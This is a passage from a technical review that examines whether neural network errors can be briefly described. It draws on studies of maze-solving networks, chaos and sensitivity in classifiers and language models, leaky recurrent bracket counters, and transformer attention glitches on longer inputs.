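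Other changes to the mazes did cause failures, even at the original size. When the start could have several openings, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of openings rose, but the researchers saw "no discernible pattern" beyond that. Some answers were one or two pixels off, and others were missing large parts of the path. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis because it relies on what people noticed when they looked at the answers, and an automated search for rules might have found more.

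Mazes with loops gave the opposite result. Dead-end filling is a simple method that repeatedly blocks off any square with only one way out, except the start and finish, until none remain. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the correct path. A loop has no dead end, so the method leaves it in place and gives a wrong answer. DT-Net made the same mistake. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when both were wrong.

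A few lines of code therefore predict nearly all of this network's errors on mazes with loops, although these mazes were outside its training distribution. A full account would still have to list the roughly 1,700 mismatches separately or explain them some other way. The code is short, readable and probably fast, so it counts against the hypothesis for this kind of failure. But it doesn't predict the same network's errors on mazes with several openings at the start, which dead-end filling solves and DT-Net often doesn't. Nobody has found a short description of those errors.

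### Ridges of sensitivity between classes

Many networks are feedforward, meaning they pass each input once through a fixed series of layers, so there is no long run over which to average the growth of a tiny change to the input. Researchers instead compute a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures the average rate of this growth per layer, from the first layer to the last. The exponent varies with the input, so it can be plotted as a map of the input space.

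Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, mapped these exponents for small classifiers trained to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. In narrow, deep networks, the large exponents formed a ridge along the circle, where the answer changes from one class to the other. Away from the ridge, small changes faded. Very wide networks had hardly any ridge, apparently because they separate the classes differently. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) also found ridges on the decision boundaries of classifiers whose state changes continuously. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) develops a mathematical theory linking the direction of greatest stretching to the boundary.

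Storm and colleagues repeated the analysis on handwritten digits with a network of 16 hidden layers and 20 units per layer. The images formed ten clusters, one for each digit, with low or negative exponents in the middle and higher ones at the edges. The network made more errors on test images with larger exponents. Predictions from ten networks trained from different random starting weights were also less certain, on average, for those images.

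This gives a partial summary of the errors, which are more common near the borders between classes. Like the cut-off on input length in the earlier 50-in-1,000 example, it saves bits by identifying a smaller group where the errors are concentrated. But it isn't a fast description, because computing the exponent requires running the network and calculating its derivatives, which takes more work than just getting the answer.

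A ridge of high sensitivity also marks where the answer changes, whether or not the answer is wrong there. The classifier that had learned to rely on the background could confidently label a cow in a desert as a camel without showing high sensitivity at that input. Sensitivity is therefore a better guide to borderline mistakes than to errors from learning the wrong rule.

### Sensitivity in language models

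Chaos is harder to measure in a language model. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) separates three processes that can each amplify small differences: passing an input through the layers, training the weights, and generating text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. During generation, the model rereads all the text so far. Because that text keeps growing, the state never returns to an earlier one, and the usual definitions of a loop or a long-run exponent don't directly apply. Within a single pass, Farid found that training made each layer of the Pythia models stretch small differences more, but also made the directions of greatest stretching less aligned from one layer to the next.

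Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoided the problem of growing text by changing how the model runs. An ordinary model picks one token and reads it back. Jones instead fed back an average of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and kept the prompt and the amount of text fixed. This turns the model into a map from one list of numbers to another, like x → 4x(1 − x) but with 896 numbers in the smallest model.

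Jones tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found both repetition and chaos in all three main model families. Small changes in two settings could move a model from one to the other. In one repeating state, the most likely tokens read "is it is it", while a nearby chaotic state switched irregularly between paragraphs about "The question" and "The existence". *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) likewise reports a small positive exponent of about 0.2 in a recurrent self-attention model with 96 million parameters.

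Chaos had a practical effect on whether Jones could repeat a run. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group calculations into batches. Jones ran 192 chaotic loops and 192 repeating ones twice at high precision, changing only the grouping. The text came out different in 173 of the chaotic loops and in 7 of the repeating ones. (At the lower precision common in practice, almost all the runs separated within a step or two, whether they were chaotic or not.)

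Jones tested whether chaos predicts mistakes, using 4,000 multiplications of two-digit numbers that the model answered in the ordinary way, by sampling tokens. Its answers were 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts for which the feedback loop was chaotic, but those problems were also harder. After Jones adjusted for difficulty, accuracy was 0.15 points higher on the chaotic prompts, a difference well within the margin of error. In this test, knowing that a prompt produced chaos did not help predict mistakes once its difficulty was known.

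To look for sensitivity in ordinary generation, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and followed the model's hidden states as it reasoned in text. The runs' states diverged in sudden jumps. One likely reason is that a small difference has little visible effect until it changes which token the model picks, after which the two runs continue from different text. Jaca and colleagues also found that the attention and feedforward layers amplify differences, while normalization (which rescales the state) and the connections that carry the state past each layer counteract this.

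*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) examines changes close to the size of rounding errors in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Most changes disappeared completely, but a few caused a sudden jump in the model's final state. The researchers then adjusted the prompt "The capital of France is" until the two most likely next tokens were nearly tied, and mapped which one ranked first as they varied the input in steps of 10^−10. About one in six pairs of neighboring points gave different tokens, and the map contained roughly 800 or more separate regions.

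A description of the model's answers in such a region would have to reproduce every rounding step, which requires the details of the hardware as well as the weights. However, Islam and colleagues deliberately created the tie, and on the original prompt the right token should have a clear lead. The result shows that behavior with no visible pattern exists at very fine scales, but it doesn't show that this behavior accounts for many errors on normal inputs.

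Rounding matters more in long reasoning, where near-ties between candidate tokens are common and an early difference can affect everything that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with the model always picking the most likely token. At 16-bit precision, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across these combinations. At 32-bit precision, the variation almost vanished. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), reasoning models in that comparison produced different text within about 100 tokens on essentially every problem.

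However, different text often leads to the same answer. Jones changed the batch size for three reasoning models and found that 10% to 22% of their sampled answers to school mathematics problems changed. All 132 changes were on problems where the model reached its length limit in at least one run. When it finished within the limit in both runs, none of 477 answers changed. On those problems, the answer stayed the same even though the reasoning was sensitive to batch size, much as DT-Net's path through the maze could stay the same while its hidden state kept moving. The variation is also avoidable. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes software that guarantees bit-identical results on different types of GPU.

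### Unpredictable training

Training is a repeated process too, and it can be unpredictable even when the finished network is not. Its state is the full list of weights, which each training step maps to a new list. A basin is the set of starting weights from which training ends up in the same place. If basins have simple borders, slightly changing a starting point well inside one does not change the result. In a riddled basin, every point has starting points arbitrarily close to it that lead somewhere else.

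Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, measured how sensitive training is to a network's starting weights. They trained pairs of networks whose starting weights differed by at most a small amount ε. The fraction of pairs that ended in different places was roughly proportional to ε^φ, where φ is called the uncertainty exponent. If φ is 1, halving ε halves the fraction. In a tiny network with only four weights, φ was 0.08, so ε would have to be about 6,000 times smaller to halve the fraction.

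The researchers trained about 500,000 networks. In their main example, an image classifier trained on handwritten digits with half the labels scrambled, φ was indistinguishable from zero across ten orders of magnitude. In 48% of cases, changing the last bit of a single starting weight led training to switch off a different set of units. Networks with different units switched off could in principle still give the same answers, but in practice pairs of networks disagreed on about 2.9% of images, however close their starting weights were. Lower learning rates made the outcome reproducible but worsened the networks' performance.

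Ly and Gong show that the tiny network meets the known mathematical conditions for riddling, but for the larger networks they report only behavior consistent with it. They also explain how riddling differs from chaos. In a chaotic system with a single attractor (a set of states that trajectories settle into), one can't forecast the exact path but knows which region it will stay in. With riddled basins, one can't predict even the final destination without knowing the exact starting point.

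This means that the architecture, the data and nearly exact starting weights are not enough to predict, before training, which images a network will get wrong, at least among the few percent on which such networks disagree. This unpredictability doesn't affect how long a description of the errors has to be once training is over and the weights are fixed. A network whose starting weights lay in a riddled basin could still make errors that can be described in one sentence.

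## Recurrent networks trained to count

Counting is a good task for testing the hypothesis because its rule is short and test strings of any length are easy to generate with correct answers. A small recurrent network also has to store the count in a few numbers that can be read at every step. Researchers have trained recurrent networks to count since at least 1995.

Two versions of the task are common. In one, the network reads some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb, and has to predict when the b's will stop. In the other, it reads a string of brackets and has to report after each one whether any bracket is still open. A network can solve both by adding 1 for one symbol, subtracting 1 for the other, and detecting when the total returns to 0.

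### A counter that leaks

The simplest recurrent network has a single number, h, as its hidden state. It starts at 0 and changes with each bracket:

h ← w·h + 1 for an opening bracket

h ← w·h − 1 for a closing bracket

If the weight w is exactly 1, h always equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets. If w is slightly less than 1, a small fraction of the count leaks away at every step. After n opening brackets, h is 1 + w + … + w^(n−1), which equals (1 − w^n)/(1 − w). The next n closing brackets multiply this by w^n and subtract the same sum, so the leftover is:

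−(1 − w^n)² / (1 − w)

When the total leak is small, this is about −(1 − w)n². The leftover is negative because the opening brackets came first and had longer to fade.

Suppose w is 0.999 and the network classifies a string as balanced whenever h is within 0.5 of 0. At n = 22, h ends at −0.47, so the answer is right. At n = 23, it ends at −0.52, and the answer is wrong there and for every larger n. The network also classifies the 23-pair string as balanced one bracket too early, because h has already fallen to 0.48.

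For any balanced string, as long as the total leak is small, the leftover is about −(1 − w) times the sum of the running counts (the number of open brackets after each step). For n opening brackets followed by n closing brackets, that sum is n². In a string like ()(), at most one bracket is ever open, so the sum grows much more slowly. With w at 0.999, the network handles more than 7,500 characters of this alternating string, but it fails on 46 characters if all the opening brackets come first.

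This network is wrong on nearly all long, deeply nested strings, yet one readable line of code and the value of w reproduce every error. For n opening brackets followed by n closing ones, evaluating the formula takes a few operations, while running the network takes 2n steps. Small inaccuracies can therefore build up over a long input without making the errors complex.

### Conditions for exact counting

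El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, proved the conditions under which a linear cell like this counts exactly. Let a be the amount an opening bracket adds to the state and b the amount a closing bracket adds. The state is 0 for exactly those strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets if and only if w = 1 and a = −b.

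A few short strings prove that both conditions are necessary. The string () must end at 0, so b = −wa. The strings (()) and ()() must also end at 0, and setting their final states equal gives b − a = w(b − a). So either w = 1, which makes b = −a, or a = b. But if a = b, the first equation gives w = −1, and the unbalanced string (( would also end at 0, which is wrong. Conversely, if both conditions hold, each opening bracket adds a to the state and each closing bracket subtracts a, so the state after n opening and m closing brackets is (n − m)a.

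This argument uses only strings of up to four characters, so a cell that gave exactly 0 on the right short strings, and only on those, would count correctly on strings of any length. But training only requires a classifier to put each string on the right side of a threshold, not to give exact zeros, and many slightly wrong values of w do that on short strings. El-Naggar and colleagues trained linear cells to decide whether a string has more opening than closing brackets, using strings of 2, 4 or 8 characters. The weights came closer to the exact conditions as the training strings got longer, but generally did not meet them. In one set of ten cells trained on 8-character strings, all ten classified those strings perfectly, but accuracy on 50-character strings averaged 92.7% and was 78.7% in the worst run.

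In *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023) extended the result to a ReLU cell, which ignores surplus closing brackets because its state can't go below 0. It counts exactly if and only if w = 1, a = −b and a is positive. This proof uses ever longer strings. If w is above 1, a long enough run of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing brackets leaves a positive remainder. If w is below 1, the count levels off during a long run of opening brackets, and the state reaches 0 while a bracket is still open. If w is 1, the error from any mismatch between a and b grows in proportion to n. A leak causes more error on deep strings, because its effect grows with n².

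A ReLU cell with hand-set weights that met the three conditions made no errors on any test, but no trained cell met them exactly. Even cells that started with the correct weights moved away from them during training. To find out why, El-Naggar and colleagues calculated the loss for a grid of weights around the correct ones. The correct weights gave the longest run of right answers, but the lowest loss was elsewhere on the grid, so minimizing the loss led away from exact counting.

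### Failures on strings of 1,000 brackets

In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained three kinds of single-cell network (ReLU, LSTM and GRU) on balanced strings of 2 to 50 brackets. A GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is similar to an LSTM but has fewer gates. After every bracket, the network had to report whether the string so far was balanced. The researchers then tested ten networks of each kind on 100 strings of 1,000 brackets. Many ReLU networks never learned the task, so the researchers trained 30 and tested the best ten.

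| Cell | Strings of 52–100 brackets with no errors | Position of first error in 1,000 brackets, average | Lowest average in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 917 | 802 |
| ReLU | 74% | 872 | 543 |
| GRU | 93% | 473 | 435 |

Only one of the 30 networks, a ReLU cell, got any of the 1,000-bracket strings completely right, and it got 4 out of 100. ReLU cells also varied most between runs, with accuracy on strings of 52 to 100 brackets ranging from 34% to 100%.

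To see how each type fails, El-Naggar and colleagues used a string that began with 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. They ran it through 60 networks of each type, saved at different stages of training. Most LSTMs failed shortly before position 1,000, where the count should return to 0. They reached 0 too early, as a leaky counter does. A linear counter with w = 0.9999 would reach 0 after about 476 of the 500 closing brackets.

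ReLU cells mostly failed exactly at position 1,000. Their closing brackets subtracted slightly less than their opening brackets had added, so a remainder was left when the count should have been 0. Some failed earlier, which means closing brackets can also subtract slightly too much. The errors of both LSTMs and ReLU cells therefore look like drift, a small inaccuracy that builds up in one direction.

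GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, because closing brackets subtracted much more when the count was high. This looks like saturation. A GRU has to fit its count into a limited range, so it can't keep adding the same amount for every opening bracket. Suppose, for simplicity, that each bracket moves the state by 0.01 but the state can't go above 1. After 100 opening brackets, the other 400 have no effect, and the first 100 closing brackets bring the state back to 0. In a GRU, the steps shrink gradually instead of stopping at a hard limit. Drift can also eventually turn into saturation, because the leaky counter's state can never exceed 1/(1 − w), which is 1,000 when w is 0.999.

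The later ReLU experiments show that depth matters more than length. El-Naggar and colleagues trained some cells on a version of the task with many surplus closing brackets, which keep the count low. In one setup, five cells learned the task from random weights. All five made no errors on 1,000-character strings of this kind, where the highest count averaged 7.4. On balanced strings of the same length, where the highest count averaged 56.1, the same cells got about 3% right.

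The leaky-counter formula suggests why training on short strings wasn't enough. Among strings of up to 50 brackets, the deepest has 25 opening brackets followed by 25 closing ones, so the running counts add up to 625. A linear counter handles that string as long as w is within about 0.0008 of 1. In the balanced 1,000-bracket strings, an average of 27 brackets were open at each step, which gives a sum of about 27,000. The counter is right at the end of such a string only if w is within about 0.00002 of 1, a much tighter limit than the training strings impose.

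In the 2022 experiment, the loss on short held-out strings, which is quick to measure, accounted for about half of the variation in where the LSTMs first failed, but less than a tenth of the variation for ReLU cells. The loss therefore gives a rough forecast of where an LSTM will first fail, but it doesn't identify which answers will be wrong.

If a summary means a readable description, these results count against the hypothesis. Someone who knows that an LSTM undercounts deep strings can predict roughly where it will fail on a new string. Nobody has fitted a drift or saturation formula to these trained cells and checked how many of their errors it reproduces, so it is unknown how complete the description is. The published results also give only the position of the first error in each string, not the pattern of later errors.

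### Counting by oscillation

Some recurrent networks keep count without any number that rises and falls with the count. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained 20 networks with two hidden units on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, with up to 11 of each. After two million training symbols, four networks handled strings with up to 12 of each letter, and one handled up to 18.

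Wiles and Elman found that both units oscillated, though they had expected to find a unit whose activity rose steadily with each a. During the a's, one unit's activity jumped back and forth around a fixed value, landing a little closer to it each time. When the b's began, that unit shut off and the other's activity moved outward in growing jumps until it crossed a threshold that signaled the end of the string. Wiles and Elman compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

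In an idealized version, each a multiplies the distance from the fixed value by 0.8, and each b multiplies it by 1.25. Because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, n b's exactly undo n a's. The logarithm of the distance is then an ordinary counter. Exact counting requires the two factors to cancel, much as it requires a = −b in a linear cell. If the factor for b is 1% too small, the distance after n of each letter is only 0.99^n of what it should be. Since 0.99^22 is about 0.8, the count is off by a full letter at n = 22. One number, the mismatch between the two factors, again describes the failure.

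But this method is more fragile than a linear counter. After 85 a's, the distance would be about 6 billionths of its starting value, and a disturbance of that size would ruin the count. Wiles and Elman still got their best network to reach n = 85 by adjusting its recurrent weights by hand. This fits the idea that the main limit had been a small mismatch between winding and unwinding.

Further training made the networks worse. After three million symbols, none was correct beyond n = 11. Many had gone back to predicting that the next letter would match the current one, as most of the 20 networks had done all along. This failure is easy to summarize because that one rule describes every answer.

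Rodríguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, found that some similar networks store counts indirectly, in trajectories sensitive to slight displacements. Errors in such a network could be hard to predict without knowing its state precisely. Chaos may also matter in some cases. In *Divergent Internal Dynamics for Identical Behavior*, a network that had to switch its output every ten trials was chaotic while it failed on longer sequences and became periodic once it generalized.

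### A loss that favors exact counting

An LSTM can count exactly in principle. The gate on its old state plays the role of w, and the gate's value comes from a function that approaches 1 without reaching it. If the gate's input is large enough, however, a computer rounds the value to exactly 1.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, used this to build an LSTM by hand for the a's-and-b's task. The network had three hidden units and used values of 127 to push its gates to their limits. It was correct for every n up to 1,500, and one can show that it is correct for any n.

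Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out strings. This network was trained on strings with up to 21 of each letter and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to predict the end of the string one letter too soon, because its count had leaked. Over all n up to 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right. One early ending per string would lower accuracy by well under 1%, so the network must mispredict many letters on longer strings, as expected from a growing leak.

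The ordinary loss hardly distinguishes the two networks. Both scored 0.358 on the training data, and another trained network scored slightly better (0.357) but did worse on long strings. Designers often add a penalty on large weights to encourage simple solutions, but here the penalty favors the leaky network, because the hand-built one needs large weights to keep its gates at their limits.

Lan and colleagues tried a penalty on description length instead. They wrote every weight as a fraction and counted the bits needed to encode its numerator and denominator. By this measure, 127 is simpler than 0.683 (683/1000). They added these bits to the ordinary loss, which gives a two-part code like the one Grünwald describes. The hand-built network scored about 3,920, and the best score in the region around the trained network was about 5,880. Almost all of the difference came from the weights.

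This measures description length directly, and the network that is right on strings of every length has the shorter description. The leaky network's errors may still be simple to describe. If it fails on every string from n = 73 on, as a leak would imply, identifying the failed strings up to n = 1,500 takes about 11 bits. Describing which letters it gets wrong in each string would take more bits, perhaps enough for a formula with a few constants. Nobody has measured that length, but it would probably be far below 5,880 bits.

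The search around each network covered only a small part of the possible weights, so a leaky network with an even better score could exist elsewhere. The description-length penalty jumps when the weights change slightly, so ordinary gradient training can't optimize it. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that used an evolutionary search instead and found networks that are provably correct at any length, both for a's and b's and for balanced brackets. In *What Really Counts*, El-Naggar (2024) gave recurrent networks a built-in module that can only hold whole numbers, and these networks did better than standard ones.

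### Networks that generalized to longer inputs

Ordinary gradient training sometimes produces a network that works on sequences far longer than those it was trained on. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on streaming parity, where the network reads 0s and 1s and must output whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After training on every sequence of up to 10 symbols, it gave correct answers on sequences of up to 10,000.

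To see what the network had learned, van Rossem and Saxe recorded its hidden state after each training sequence and treated nearly identical states as one. Early in training, the states formed a branching tree, with a separate state for each sequence. Then many of them merged. Once every new symbol led back to a state that already existed, the network had become a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. From then on, its behavior was settled for sequences of any length. The final automaton had many redundant states, but merging the equivalent ones left two, for odd and even.

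Their explanation starts with two sequences that require the same answers however they continue. If the network answers correctly after the first, moving the second's hidden state closer to the first's improves the answers after the second. Gradient descent can therefore pull the two states together. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs of states that merged required the same answers on every continuation.

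Merging happened only with enough training data and small enough initial weights. As either changed, the networks' accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped abruptly from chance to perfect. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results for other tasks generated from random automata with up to seven states.

Parity is easier than bracket counting in that it needs only two states, while a bracket counter needs a new state for every extra level of depth. Merging states can't produce an unlimited counter, because a finite automaton can only count up to a fixed maximum. A parity network can also correct small errors in its state by pulling it back toward "odd" or "even". A linear counter can't do this, so a count of 3.02 is never corrected to 3.

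*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) cites proofs that linear recurrent networks can't track parity, or any other repeating cycle, if their multipliers can't be negative. A linear cell could track parity by flipping the sign of its state at every 1, but this requires a negative multiplier.

The recurrent networks in *Generalization in counting recurrent neural networks arises from emergent number-line representations* trained on problems with counts up to 5 and then generalized to counts up to 9. They fed their running total back in at every step, and their activity moved steadily along something like a number line. The researchers call this movement drift, but it is how the networks count rather than an accumulating error. The networks generalized best while their activity stayed within ranges they had visited in training and where they responded linearly. This gives a simple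 rule for when to expect mistakes, but it doesn't predict which wrong count a network will give. Language models also lose the exact count beyond some limit, and according to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), only a weakened representation of size remains in their early layers.

### A better test of complex errors

None of these studies measured how many bits it takes to describe a network's errors. For single-cell networks, the number can't be very large, because it is limited by the number of bits in the weights. An LSTM with one cell has about two dozen weights, or roughly 800 bits at 32 bits each. Experiments on networks this small can show that errors follow a drift or saturation formula, but those errors can hardly be complex in the sense the hypothesis requires.

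Van Rossem and Saxe's unsuccessful parity networks are a better test case. Each has about 10,600 weights, or about 340,000 bits, while the correct rule is very short. The networks fit their training sequences but are wrong on about half of all longer sequences. Their errors could be drift, saturation, oscillation or something with no short description, and nobody has determined which.

A network can score at chance and still make errors that are easy to summarize. If it reported the parity of only the last ten symbols, it would be right half the time on random longer sequences, but one sentence would describe all its errors. To check whether a network's errors are this simple, researchers could record them on more than 340,000 long sequences, enough that a list of patternless errors would take more space than the network's weights, and then search for a shorter program that predicts them.

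## Transformers on inputs longer than their training data

At every position, a transformer attends to the whole input so far instead of keeping a running total that can leak or saturate. Its problems with long inputs come from how it numbers positions, how it averages over them and how many layers it has.

### Why length strains a transformer

Attention by itself ignores word order, so designers add information about each token's position. Some models learn a separate list of numbers for every position. Training never adjusts the lists for positions past the end of the longest training example, so the network uses arbitrary values for those positions when an input is longer.

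Other models get position information from a formula that works at any length, but the effect of a small flaw in the learned coefficients can grow with distance. In the simplest version, the current position i gives each earlier position j a score that includes a term c × i × j. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) proves that a one-layer model of this kind can find the right token at every length only if c is exactly zero. Training on short sequences only has to make c small, just as it only has to bring a recurrent counter's leak close to zero.

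Suppose the right token is at position 1, its content puts it 5 points ahead of the current token, and c is 0.00001. At position 500, the extra term cuts that lead to about 2.5 points, so the lookup still works. From about position 708, the current token scores higher, so the model reads it instead. Liu and colleagues saw this kind of drift in a one-layer model trained on sequences of 500 symbols. On a sequence of 834 symbols, the early positions attended to the right token, but the last ones attended entirely to recent tokens that held no useful information.

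Averaging causes a different problem. Attention turns scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If scores can only range from −3 to 3, a single position can get at most 91% of the weight among 40 positions, 50% among 400 and 9% among 4,000. The lookup then returns a blend of many tokens. This may do no harm, because the network can learn to cancel out what irrelevant tokens contribute, but it matters more when many other tokens carry the same kind of information as the right one.

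Averaging also makes counting hard. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that, without position information, attention over a string of 0s and 1s depends only on the ratio between them, so ten of each give the same result as a hundred of each. A network can still compute the total from the share of attention that falls on a single marker at the start, but this share barely changes as a long string grows. It is 1/1,000 for 1,000 positions and 1/1,001 for 1,001, and bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounds both to the same value.

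The number of layers limits how many steps a transformer can do in sequence. If each layer could only merge neighboring pairs of results, six layers would combine 64 items, but an input of 100 items would leave two partial results uncombined. Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, link the depth of a calculation to the number of layers in this way. They also note that researchers use "length generalization" both for adding two longer numbers and for adding more numbers, which are different problems. Writing out intermediate steps eases the limit on sequential steps, because the model makes a new pass through its layers for every token it writes.

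Each fault alone would produce errors with a fairly short description. Position drift makes the model copy a specific wrong token, dilution pulls the answer toward an average of the context, and having too few layers leaves part of the input out of the answer. In a network with dozens of attention heads, all three can happen at once.

### Attention glitches

Liu and colleagues studied the flip-flop, a task that requires remembering one bit. The input alternates between instructions and bits. "Write" stores the bit that follows it, "ignore" leaves the memory unchanged, and after "read" the model must output the stored bit. If the input is write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read, the answer is 0. A model that always finds the most recent write and copies its bit makes no errors.

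Every sequence had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions. In training, 80% of the instructions were ignores and the rest were split evenly between reads and writes, so each sequence had about 26 writes. The out-of-distribution tests kept the same length but changed the mix. Dense sequences had 10% ignores and about 115 writes. Sparse sequences had 98% ignores and three or four writes, so the model often had to look back a hundred instructions or more. The sparse sequences were no longer than the training data, but like longer inputs, they required the model to find a token much farther back than usual.

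The main model had six layers and 19 million weights. After training on 160,000 sequences, it made no errors on 26,508 reads in new sequences of the same kind. Nearly all the other transformers in the study also made no errors on such sequences, except for some that had failed to learn the task. On the out-of-distribution tests, most of them made occasional errors on both sparse and dense sequences. Liu and colleagues called these errors attention glitches.

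A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 weights made no errors on the same tests in any of 100 training runs, although it trained on a twentieth as much data. Liu and colleagues note that recurrent networks might still fail over extremely long gaps. In a broader comparison across 18 artificial languages, *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2025) found that simple RNNs and LSTMs often beat transformers, though no design generalized perfectly on the more complex languages.

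To get rid of the glitches, Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 transformers with different settings. Attention sharpening, which adds a penalty during training when attention spreads over many positions, cut errors about tenfold. Randomly blanking half of the numbers that represent each token, a strong form of dropout, cut errors on sparse sequences about a hundredfold. More data and longer training helped on sparse sequences but made dense ones worse, and a model's size had no clear relationship to its error rate. None of these changes reliably eliminated the errors.

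Adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data worked best, and 6 of 25 runs then made no errors. But those sequences were no longer out of distribution, so this result doesn't show that the network had become better at handling unfamiliar ones.

Language models had similar trouble with a version in plain English, in which Alice turns a light on or off while Bob eats fruit. Liu and colleagues tested models with up to 20 billion parameters. The larger ones could follow the light's state, but they erred more often as the story got longer. These models are now several generations old.

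### How unpredictable the glitches are

Liu and colleagues describe the errors as unpredictable, which makes their study the most direct evidence from transformers for the hypothesis. One of their two main reasons is that error rates varied widely between networks that differed only in their random seed, and even between checkpoints from the same training run. In-distribution accuracy didn't predict these differences, because it was perfect in almost every case. But as with the image classifiers that Ly and Gong trained, variation between training runs doesn't show that the errors of one finished network lack a pattern.

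For their other evidence, they plotted a single network's wrong answers by the number of ignores since the last read or write, and found that the errors were not concentrated at particular distances. They describe this as a quick check that the errors are diverse. It rules out one simple pattern, that the network fails whenever the distance is close to a certain length, but they did not report looking for others.

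The paper's analysis suggests several possible causes of the errors. In a small model with sharpened attention, one error occurred because attention had settled on a write near the start of the sequence. If that were the usual cause, the rule "answers with an early bit" would predict many errors. If the cause were dilution, where attention is spread over too many positions, the model would instead answer with whichever bit was written more often. Nobody has published a count of how many glitches either rule would predict.

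The test sets are also too small to show that a description of the errors must be as long as the weights. If the main model is wrong on one in 1,000 of the 353,875 reads in the sparse test, listing its errors takes only about 4,000 bits, even if they have no pattern. Its 19 million weights take about 304 million bits at 16 bits each. At that error rate, the test would need about 27 billion reads for the list to be as long as the weights. The result therefore fits the hypothesis but does not test its strong form. It does show that nobody has a readable description of these errors, even though the task takes one sentence to explain.

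Later work explains why the task is difficult for transformers. Liu and colleagues show that two layers with one attention head are enough for any fixed length, but their construction needs larger attention weights for longer sequences. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) argues that, at fixed precision, ordinary attention has no general way to locate the most recent write. *TRA* (2025) attributes length failures to a conflict between a token's meaning and its position, which standard attention combines in one score. *PaTH Attention* (2025) proposes a different position encoding and proves that two layers of it can solve the task almost perfectly up to any chosen length, with precision that grows only slowly as the length increases. These explanations concern the architecture in general and don't identify which reads a particular network will get wrong.

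### Theories of which tasks extend to longer inputs

Predictions about a model's failures can cover when errors begin, in terms of task or input length, or which individual inputs the model gets wrong and what it answers instead. Knowing where errors begin, such as at a length cut-off, can shorten a record of them, but a complete description also needs the individual inputs and wrong answers.

The best-developed theory of the onset of errors uses RASP, a small programming language whose instructions imitate the operations of a transformer. A restricted version called C-RASP can count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, it can check whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It can't compute parity, because comparing counts doesn't determine whether a count is odd or even.

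*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, if a C-RASP program exists for a task, an idealized learner trained on ever longer inputs will eventually settle on a single algorithm that is correct at all lengths. The framework's difficult cases include parity and a simplified flip-flop, although a machine with two or three states can solve either.

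Experimental results have largely matched the theory. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program and tend to fail on tasks that don't. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages with a program and fell steadily with length for those without one, and this trend held across random seeds. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses the theory to derive predictions about retrieving and copying text, to compare with the behavior of pretrained language models.

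A guarantee that learning will eventually succeed doesn't specify how much training data is enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) argues that this matters in practice because scaling laws, which forecast a model's loss from its size and data, fail to forecast length generalization. For example, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) explains that theory predicts transformers will succeed on PARITY_k, a restricted family of parity problems, because it has C-RASP programs. Transformers appear to fail on it, and the suggested explanation is that they would need an astronomically large sample to succeed. No algorithm can calculate the necessary training length for every C-RASP program, but some simpler classes have computable limits.

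Henry and colleagues prove a different kind of bound, for transformers that store numbers at a fixed precision. If two of these transformers give the same answers on every string up to a certain length, they also agree on all longer strings. A trained model that differs anywhere from a correct transformer must therefore make at least one mistake within that length. The length can far exceed that of any training example, and the theorem doesn't restrict what the mistakes look like.

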